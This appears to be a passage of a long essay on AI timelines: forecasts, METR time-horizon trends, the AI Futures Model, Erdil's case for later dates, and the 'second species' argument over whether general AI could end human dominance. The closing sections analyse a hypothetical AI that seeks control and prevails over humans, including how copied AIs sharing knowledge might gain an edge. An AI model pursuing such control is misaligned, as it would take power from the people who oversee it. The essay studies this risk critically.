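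Ord suggests responding to such disagreement by spreading one's forecast across everyone's views. But that doesn't settle how much weight each group should get, and a group that has predicted AI well so far should presumably get more.

### Early predictions came too soon

In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. No machine in 1985 came close to this. But Michie's 1972 survey suggests that Simon was more optimistic than most of his colleagues.

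In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of human-level AI, the earliest from around 1950. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts, and the predictions current in 2012 were much like the ones that had already failed. A date about twenty years away is soon enough to interest people but far enough off that few of them will hold the forecaster to it.

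The pattern Armstrong and Sotala found is a reason to distrust forecasts that general AI is about twenty years away, whoever makes them, though such a forecast could still come true. It doesn't count especially against the people with the earliest dates today. The forecasts that fit it are LEAP's medians, which are 21 and 24 years ahead, and the surveyed researchers' 2042, which was 18 years ahead when they gave it. Hassabis's forecast doesn't fit the pattern, and it can be checked by the end of 2029.

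### Recent predictions came too late

Since early 2025, most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company heads slightly overestimated it. Todd is a member of the LEAP panel and also scored his own forecasts.

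| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
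| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most other people's, so the typical forecaster underestimated the results by even more. He expected AI to reach 97 percent on FrontierMath in 2030, but AI nearly reached that score more than three years early.

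The third measure is an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes the standard figures. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP about it in spring 2026, the best published figure at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. METR announced a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

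Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. The first is that AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. He often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new, but the new pace continued. The second is that he misread test scores. A score that rises from 2 to 4 percent has doubled, and another doubling would take a later score of 10 percent to 20. A forecaster who sees only a two-point gain might expect 12 percent instead.

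Todd's results are less damning than the number of misses suggests. The forecasts all covered the same 18 months, and most of the six misses happened because forecasters didn't expect the faster pace to continue, so together they are closer to one big miss than to six separate ones. Most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Todd may have been too optimistic about revenue, as his median forecast for the leading companies was $225 billion by the end of 2026.

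In early 2020, forecasters on one Metaculus question expected weakly general AI in about 2051. By 2023 they expected it in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The question was still open after that month passed. The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was December 2026 in late 2024 and is now September 2027. The question requires a single system to pass a fixed list of tests, so part of the delay may come from the list. Even so, the 2020 forecast was much too late, and the 2023 forecast seems to have been somewhat too early.

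Researchers have a longer record of expecting AI progress later than it came. In 2022 they expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027, but 80,000 Hours points out that it could do so by 2024 at the latest, and perhaps by 2023. Superforecasters have since moved their forecasts much earlier. In LEAP's spring survey, they expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public said 2037.

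### What a solved maths problem reveals about general AI

Forecasters were most wrong about mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve an unsolved maths problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. An OpenAI model solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, 21 months after the survey, and Todd notes that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given such a result a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted it. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

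The researchers' answer was odd even at the time, because in the same survey they gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better than people by 2042. Proving theorems is one of those tasks, so they apparently expected AI to surpass mathematicians and then take about twelve more years to solve a famous problem. Such a gap is possible, since human mathematicians had failed at these problems for decades, but it is more likely that few respondents checked whether their two answers were consistent.

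A 28-year error in forecasting when AI will master mathematics doesn't imply an equal error in forecasting general AI. Suppose general AI needs ten abilities and arrives when the last of them does. If one ability arrives early, the date for general AI doesn't change unless that ability was due last or its early arrival suggests the others will be early too. Chess is the classic example of an ability that arrived without the others. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in the late 1950s that a computer would be world champion within ten years. It took about forty, and Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess.

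Mathematics could be another special case, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. Programs can also be tested automatically, but most work has no such check. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI tests favour tidy tasks because a machine has to mark them. He compares the trends in those tests with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and finds that the tasks AI can handle in real work are much shorter than the tests suggest. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI completed reliably inside OpenAI also grew far more slowly than the test trends predicted, so the gap was widening.

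Hassabis said in April 2026 that AI systems still could not keep learning from new experience, lost track of information over long tasks and made basic mistakes in reasoning. If he is right, one of these problems will probably be the last to be solved before general AI arrives, and a proof about fluid flow is weak evidence of when that will happen.

But the comparison with chess is limited. Deep Blue was built for one game, whereas the systems that beat the forecasts in mathematics also write software, and their makers improved both abilities with largely the same methods. GPT-6 Astra, which verified the Navier–Stokes proof, also did well in unfamiliar environments. Other abilities are therefore more likely to arrive early too. The proof also removes one reason for expecting general AI late. Todd had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having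 new ideas, but in mathematics that gap turned out to be small.

The recent misses are a good reason to move forecasts of a late arrival earlier, but by much less than 28 years. They count most against forecasts that assumed AI would lack original ideas, and least against those based on the difficulty of robotics, memory or messy everyday work.

### Whether to believe the heads of AI companies

Company heads have reasons to say that AGI is near, since it helps them raise money and recruit. People who doubt it are also less likely to run an AI company in the first place. Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously. In August 2026 he gave up day-to-day charge of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, saying he did so because AGI was close. He may well have meant it,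 but it was also a convenient reason to give. Reuters' *Google shakes up AI leadership, DeepMind CEO Hassabis new chief scientist* reports that Google's main new model was overdue at the time and that several of its best-known researchers were leaving.

Their record looks poor under strict grading. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and judged four of them wrong. Three of the four came from company heads. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code in 2025, Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The one success was a gold medal for AI at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

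Todd judges these forecasts much more favorably. He thinks that when company heads said something would happen in six months, anyone who assumed it would take six to eighteen would have done pretty well. The two assessments differ partly because the ledger collects only the most attention-grabbing predictions and marks each one pass or fail, so a forecast that comes true six months late counts the same as one that never comes true.

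Company heads also know things that outsiders don't. In November 2026 METR published an investigation based on Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same for months. People who dismissed those statements as hype were wrong in this case. The report surprised many outside forecasters, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected progress to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast. Outsiders couldn't see some of the evidence, because the change in pace becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

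After the report came out, several well-known forecasters moved their dates earlier, including Paul Christiano and the AI Futures Project, which now expects AI to be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027. The LEAP panel, the safety leaders and Ord gave their dates before the report, and some of them would probably give earlier ones now.

Seeing an unreleased model helps most with forecasts of the next year or so, because the public will soon see the same model. It helps much less with forecasts five years out, and no other group has shown that it can forecast that far ahead either. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. That skill is impressive, but 300 days is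 far shorter than the 20 years a forecast about general AI might cover. Sarma and colleagues add that too few of the field's forecasts have been settled to show whose probabilities deserve trust.

Todd's correction, which multiplies the predicted wait by one to three, can still give a rough adjustment to the company heads' dates. Hassabis's two to three years becomes two to nine, which puts AGI between late 2028 and late 2035. Amodei's 2026 or 2027, counted from January 2025, becomes 2026 to 2034. Todd based the correction on forecasts of months, and it may fail for forecasts of years, particularly if the last missing ability proves much harder than the rest. But both ranges include the Metaculus median of 2030 and the safety leaders' median of 2033, and both end more than a decade before the dates from LEAP.

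## Dates calculated from trends in AI progress

Some forecasters calculate a date for general AI instead of asking people for one. They choose a measurable feature of AI, work out how fast it has been growing, decide what level would amount to general AI, and extend the trend to that level. This still requires judgment, mostly in choosing the level, because nobody has yet measured a general AI. But the steps are explicit, so anyone who doubts the date can identify which one they disagree with.

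In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made an influential early forecast based on the human brain. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that computes about as much as a brain does, and when cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets would make that training affordable. Her median estimate for transformative AI was about 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040. Her estimates of the computation needed ranged over many orders of magnitude. Forecasters who calculate dates now mostly start from what AI systems can do.

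### How METR measures a time horizon

Most of these calculations use the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues introduced for METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They collected 170 tasks, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and getting a program for testing trading strategies to run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

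METR hired skilled people to do the same tasks and timed them. These people had about five years' experience on average and spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which limits how much one very slow person can distort the figure. Where METR had no usable timings, its researchers estimated the length.

Each AI then tries each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. The analysts fit a curve to the results:

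P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is 50 percent. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for 80 percent success was four to six times shorter. If it is five times shorter, an AI with a two-hour horizon succeeds on 80 percent of 24-minute tasks and, because the curve is symmetrical, on 20 percent of ten-hour tasks.

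The hours measure how long the tasks take a person, though people often misread them as the time an AI can work alone. An AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person. The 50 percent success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours. Among tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

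GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and by April 2025 OpenAI's o3 had reached 110 minutes. Over that period the horizon doubled about every seven months, but the later models were ahead of the trend. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. On a new set of harder tasks, the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours.

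### From 27 hours to a working year

If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach *H* hours in 3.6 × log₂(*H*/27) months. A horizon of one working month (about 167 hours) is 2.6 doublings away, or 9.5 months. A horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) is 6.2 doublings away, or about 22 months. AI would therefore have a 50% success rate on month-long software tasks by about September 2027 and on year-long ones by about October 2028.

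Kwa and colleagues chose a month as their target for two reasons. New employees take about that long to start producing value, so an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to learn a job as a person does. They also cite the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who argued that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people given a month for a task would surpass humans at founding companies and making scientific discoveries. But Ngo meant tasks of every kind, whereas METR's are mostly software tasks. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for a one-month horizon was mid-2029, though they said it could come in 2027 if the faster pace of 2024 and early 2025 continued, as it has so far.

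The starting figure of 27 hours is uncertain, but this has a limited effect on the calculated dates. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. People had timed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the set that METR (2026) adopted in January. The amateur analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that systematic errors in the human timings could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, an error of that size would shift the dates by only about four months.

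An error in the doubling time matters much more, because it affects every doubling still to come. ErnestScribbler's changes to the analysis never moved the doubling time by as much as 10 percent. Changing the tasks had a larger effect. When METR revised its set in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although most of the tasks were the same. ErnestScribbler also notes that METR may have given the hardest tasks to its best people, a bias outsiders can't test for. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and AI would be improving faster than METR's figures suggest.

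Some doublings of the time horizon are also easier than others. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range between late 2023 and early 2025, which may explain some of the apparent acceleration at the time. It can't explain the growth since then, from about 1 hour to 27 hours.

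It is harder to tell whether software tasks with checkable answers can stand in for other work. The tasks come with clear instructions, and nobody has to negotiate with a colleague or decide what is worth doing. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are so contrived, and the sample of people timed on them so small and biased, that the results reveal almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR concedes much of the point about the tasks. Its timings also come from people new to the project they were working on. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real repairs to make to METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than its maintainers.

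METR responds that its tests may give the wrong level of ability for real work but the right pace of improvement. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the AI is working. AI did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them about as quickly. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the comparison to other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and reports similar exponential trends with very different starting levels. If that is right, even a large gap between tests and real work would delay the date by only a few years.

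Naam uses company data to measure the gap between test results and real work. At 80 percent success, he estimates that the horizon on real research tasks is about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after he adjusts for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and 9 minutes inside Google. The tests imply horizons 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. The difference between newcomers and experts might account for a factor of ten.

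The same formula gives very different dates from these starting points. The 5.4 hours in the table is based on the assumption that the horizon for 80 percent success is still a fifth of the horizon for 50 percent success.

| Horizon in November 2026 | Doubling time | Reaches a working month | Reaches a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours, at 50% success | 3.6 months | September 2027 | October 2028 |
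| 27 hours, at 50% success | 7 months | June 2028 | July 2030 |
| 5.4 hours, at 80% success | 3.6 months | May 2028 | June 2029 |
| 16 minutes, at 80% success on OpenAI's own work | 3.6 months | September 2029 | September 2030 |
| 16 minutes, at 80% success on OpenAI's own work | 7 months | April 2032 | May 2034 |

Starting the projection from OpenAI's own work delays the date when AI can complete a working month's task by two years if the pace is the same, and by more than four and a half years if each doubling takes seven months. The later dates deserve some weight because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than predicted from the tests. But five months is a short record, and staff may give AI harder work as it improves, which would hide some of the progress.

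None of the dates in the table is strictly a date for general AI. An AI could finish year-long programming projects and still be poor at work whose results are hard to judge. METR added some work of this kind in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI systems designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who judged none of the tests useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues do find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but nobody has yet used it to calculate a trend that gives a date.

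### The AI Futures Model and its changing dates

The AI Futures Project has turned such trends into a full forecast. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI takes over coding early in 2027 and AI research later that year, and superintelligence arrives by the end of December. The project has since built a computer simulation, the AI Futures Model, and publishes new dates every few months.

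The model's first major milestone is the automated coder, which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The model projects the growth of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. It originally used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. Each author chooses their own settings, so the model gives several dates.

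| Forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The December dates were years later than the scenario's, mainly because the authors now expected a smaller speed-up from AI before it could do all the coding. Some readers took this as an admission that *AI 2027* had been wrong. The dates then moved back.

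In April, AI Futures Project gave several reasons for its earlier dates. METR's revised tasks showed faster growth, and newly tested models stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80 percent success, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. That second change removes 1.6 doublings from his forecast, or about six months at his new pace.

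By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wanted to depend less on that choice. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they admit that no one knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They add two measures that they prefer, the revenue of AI companies and how much AI speeds up programmers at those companies.

A simple version of the programming calculation uses three numbers. Kokotajlo thought that AI was making these programmers twice as fast, that the gain over their normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

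The weak point in this calculation is the starting number, how much AI already speeds up work, which nobody has measured well. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as fast, which gives a date of September 2027. A METR study measured a speed-up of only 4 to 20 percent, which gives a date between spring 2029 and spring 2030. METR thought this figure was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it. Anthropic's staff probably overestimate the help they get, and the real number is somewhere in between.

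Lifland and colleagues found it encouraging that horizons, programming speed and revenue all gave similar dates, but their uncertainty was still very large. Lifland's 80 percent interval for an automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070. All of the dates also depended on the assumption that companies would develop AI as fast as they technically could.

The largest revision, in November, concerned a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. This milestone is reached when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human team in the world working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. After METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027. In the same revision, they gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that TED-AI, which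 could automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI's help alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Three months earlier, the chance of an effect that large by November had been less than 4 percent even under Kokotajlo's settings. The assumption behind December's shift to later dates now looked badly wrong.

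The updated forecast used only the simulated futures in which AI was already speeding up progress by 1.7 times, and its median date for a superhuman researcher was February 2027. Simpler methods gave later dates. Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing which experiments to run, gave July or September 2027. Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gave late 2027, and extending its staff's estimates of their speed-up gave mid-2028.

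The agreement among these results is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them depend on data from one company and an error in that data would move them together. The filtered futures are ones to which the model gave low probability, and that model had just failed for reasons that could not be established. Outsiders can't check much of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as its most informative material. One sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained that the report "is missing too much". Zvi accepts that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, which seems a more reasonable reading of the same evidence.

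The changes of direction alone are no reason to dismiss the model, since forecasters should revise their dates when they learn something surprising, and these forecasters published their reasons each time. But Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved two years in eight months, so the latest date could easily move by as much again.

### The case for later dates

In 2025, Ege Erdil made one of the most detailed arguments for later dates, writing for the research group Epoch AI. His median estimate for the automation of all remote work was about 2045, and he gave it a 30 percent chance of happening within ten years.

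Erdil thinks forecasters extend trends in test scores without knowing what score an AI would need to replace a worker. He prefers to extend trends in revenue, because they have a natural target in the total pay for work that AI could do. Jobs that people can do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States. Scaling this up to the world, with a reduction for countries that have fewer such jobs, gives roughly $20 trillion. If the revenue of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used for AI, kept growing on trend, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. But he argues that growth this fast nearly always slows. The revenue of internet companies doubled every year in the 1990s, but after 2000 it grew about a tenth as fast. He expects the growth rate of AI revenue to fall by about 30 percent with each doubling.

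If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 43 percent longer than the one before, seven doublings take 26 years, instead of seven years at a constant pace.

So far the slowdown hasn't shown up in what customers pay for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $100 billion a year by July 2026, and in April AI Futures Project noted that Anthropic's revenue was still growing about tenfold annually. Going from $100 billion to $20 trillion takes 7.6 doublings, which would take until late 2028 at Anthropic's pace, though growth is unlikely to stay that fast. If growth started at that pace and slowed as in Erdil's method, it would take about ten years, until 2036, which is still much earlier than the date his method gave in 2025. The $20 trillion target may also be too high, since companies will usually pay less for an AI than for the workers it replaces.

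Erdil's other calculation resembles Cotra's, but concerns the cost of running AI rather than training it. He relies on Moravec's paradox, the observation that many things that are easy for people are hard for machines, because evolution has had so long to make people good at them. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and perhaps a thousand times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at long tasks with many steps. Erdil expects this advantage to keep shrinking until an AI needs about as much computation as the brain of the worker it replaces. He estimates that all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 matched only about four million brains. Matching all of humanity would take about 20 years, even with spending of $10 trillion a year.

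This is a better argument about when AI will do most of the world's work than about when general AI will exist. A company with enough chips to run a few million general AIs would have general AI long before it could replace every office worker. The earlier date might matter more for human dominance, depending on what a few million general AIs could do.

Shortages of chips and electricity could also slow AI progress, because companies have relied on training each generation of models with much more computing power. By Erdil's figures, the world spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's chips for AI in 2024. If that doubled every year, it would pass $10 trillion in 2031, nearly a tenth of what the world produces in a year. Spending can't keep doubling for long after that unless AI has greatly enlarged the economy. Chip factories and power stations also take years to build. If general AI hasn't arrived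 by the early 2030s, it may take much longer, which is one reason most timelines have a long tail.

Erdil also doubted that AI could speed up AI research much without more chips for experiments. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that the speed-up at Anthropic rules out the strongest versions of this view, though a shortage of chips could still hold research back later.

The difficulty of automating physical work is a reason to expect HLMI to arrive late, but not a reason to expect the same of general AI. Erdil excludes this difficulty by counting only remote work.

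His point about messy work has held up best. He thought forecasters who looked at coding and reasoning problems underestimated how much else a researcher's job involves. Epoch AI found AI progress speeding up mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies can train AI automatically. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its general index of AI ability.

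## The argument from human dominance over other species

Many people who expect general AI to end human dominance start from a comparison with other animals. Humans decide what happens to gorillas because humans are more intelligent, so machines more intelligent than humans could decide what happens to humans. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Humans dominate other species because of their cognitive abilities.
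2. People will build general AI.
3. General AI would quickly become far more capable than humans.
4. It would have aims that conflict with human aims, and it would seek control.
5. It would prevail.

If all five are true, human dominance will end.

The surveys, forecasts and trend calculations are evidence for the premise that people will build general AI. Their dates differ by decades, but few of the people who estimated them think general AI will never be built. The premise that AI would then quickly surpass humans comes mainly from the mathematician I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI.

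The argument's conclusion follows without the premise about other species. If people build an AI that surpasses them, seeks control and wins, then humans have lost control, whatever made them dominant in the first place. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, gives a more careful argument in six premises, none of which mentions another species, and treats the comparison with animals only as background. The comparison is useful because it makes an AI victory believable. No one has seen a machine take over a planet, but humans came to dominate Earth after they became much better at thinking than other species.

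Several premises can each be likely even though they are unlikely to all be true. Suppose someone gives an 80 percent chance to each of the four premises about AI, assuming each time that the earlier ones are true. The chance that all four are true is then 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. That is the lowest probability this person could consistently give to the end of human dominance, since it could also end in other ways, for instance if people gradually handed their decisions to obedient machines.

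### From Turing to the second species argument

In 1951 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, told an audience in Manchester that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers". He added, "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control." He referred to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a country destroyed its machines for fear that they would evolve past people.

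Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, explains the reasoning he sees behind Turing's remark. In this account, intelligence gives humans power over other species, and humans will build systems with superhuman intelligence. Humans will then have to keep power forever over systems far more powerful than themselves. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do.

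In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell called this the gorilla problem. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally started the lineage that led to humans. Gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow", Russell writes in a passage that the lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick quotes at length in *Domination*. Much of the damage came from people wanting the land gorillas lived on, which required no hatred of gorillas.

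The AI researcher Richard Ngo named the second species argument and explained more specifically how intelligence leads to control. He argues in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) that humans control the world because intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology, and that AI will eventually be better at the tasks humans rely on to keep that control. If AI doesn't want to obey, humanity could become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

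Ngo was most confident in the argument's claim that people would build AI much more intelligent than themselves, and least confident in its claim that such AI would pursue long-term, large-scale goals of its own. He also pointed out that humans succeeded because of a relentless drive to survive and thrive as well as their intelligence. An AI might not have that drive, as Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has long argued.

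Carlsmith has since shortened the argument to one premise and a conclusion: AGIs would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and that is scary. He uses this version when he has only two sentences to explain the risk, and in *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024) he calls it "very far from airtight logic". In a footnote, he adds one of the missing premises, that people wouldn't be able to stop superintelligent AIs whose goals conflicted with human interests.

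Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, drew a different lesson from the same comparison. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* quotes him predicting conflict between any two species that both want to be dominant. He proposed that humans merge with AI so that there would be only one team.

### Brains or culture

Humans usually get their way, and this is the part of the first premise that anyone can check. AI Impacts gives the example that people tend to get land that other animals also want. The dispute is about why this happens.

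In 1845 Sir John Franklin led a large, well-equipped British expedition into the Arctic to look for the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped the expedition for two winters, and all 129 men died, mostly from starvation and scurvy. Yet the Central Inuit have raised children in the same region for at least 700 years, as the anthropologist Robert Boyd points out in *Culture*, a post for the Leakey Foundation. The sailors lacked what the Inuit had learned over many generations about living there, though nobody thinks the sailors had worse brains.

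In *The cultural niche* (2011), Boyd, Richerson and Henrich argue that no human is smart enough to work out alone everything needed to survive in even one habitat. Henrich, in *The Secret of Our Success*, attributes human success to "collective brains", groups of connected people who learn from one another, rather than to innate intelligence. In *What makes us smart* (2023), Henrich and Muthukrishna call the idea that innovation comes from the raw power of individual minds the "myth of the heroic brain".

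Thinking for oneself can even do harm. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and people make it safe by a long process of soaking and toasting. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, explain that amounts of cyanide too small to taste can still cause serious harm over the years. A cook who follows the tradition without understanding it therefore does better than a clever one who stops halfway because the root already tastes fine.

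If Henrich is right, the first premise is false when "cognitive abilities" means individual brainpower. Carlsmith concedes that a single human without help or education would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. But learning from other people is also a cognitive ability, and Carlsmith counts communicating and cooperating as part of intelligence.

Culture also depends on fairly capable individuals. *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) reports an experiment in which people and simulated learners built virtual artefacts. It found that human reasoning was important for producing innovations, but groups still made more complex artefacts than any isolated individual could in the same time. *Cultural adaptation is maximised when intelligent individuals rarely think for themselves* (Miu and Morgan, 2020) describes simulations of populations of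 learners. On hard tasks, the best populations consisted of highly intelligent individuals who rarely invented anything and mostly recombined what others already knew.

Culture may never start below a minimum level of ability. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* (2026) reports that when individuals know too little, their behaviour is too unreliable for others to gain by copying it. This would help explain why most animals have so little culture, though not why humans have so much. Stout and Hecht (2017) note that neither of the two main accounts of human culture makes clear why such an exceptional capacity evolved only in humans. Henrich doesn't claim that culture was the only cause, and he traces its growth to a mix of cognitive, social and ecological conditions more than a million years ago. He warns against looking for a "magic bullet" such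 as language or tools.

The first premise therefore holds in a weaker form. Humans dominate other species because they are intelligent enough to build up knowledge together and have done so for a very long time. Ngo argues in *AGIs as collectives* that the problem for chimpanzees was millions of humans pooling what they knew, rather than any single human being able to take over the world.

### Culture could help AI even more

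This weaker premise makes one kind of AI story less plausible, in which a single brilliant machine gains power through thought alone from inside a laboratory. Franklin's men died despite their intelligence because they lacked knowledge that takes generations of trial and error to collect. To do something nobody had done before, a machine would often have to run experiments and wait for the results, however intelligent it was.

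But AI starts by learning from what people have already written down, and Russell expects every general-purpose AI to have access to all the knowledge and skills of the human race. People also pass on knowledge slowly. Training a surgeon takes more than a decade, and the skill is lost when the surgeon dies. A company that has trained one AI surgeon can copy it in minutes. Ngo expects companies to make many copies of any general AI and let them communicate, because that would get more useful work out of them. If human dominance comes from shared knowledge, a large group of general AIs would have a stronger form of the same advantage.

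A drawback of copying, though, is that identical AIs would be poor at having different ideas. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* identifies differences in ideas as one of three things that determine how innovative a group is, along with how much its members interact and how accurately they pass things on. AI copies could be excellent at the other two, but a million copies of one model might all make the same mistake, while a million people would make many different ones. Companies could reduce this problem by running several models or giving the copies different experience.

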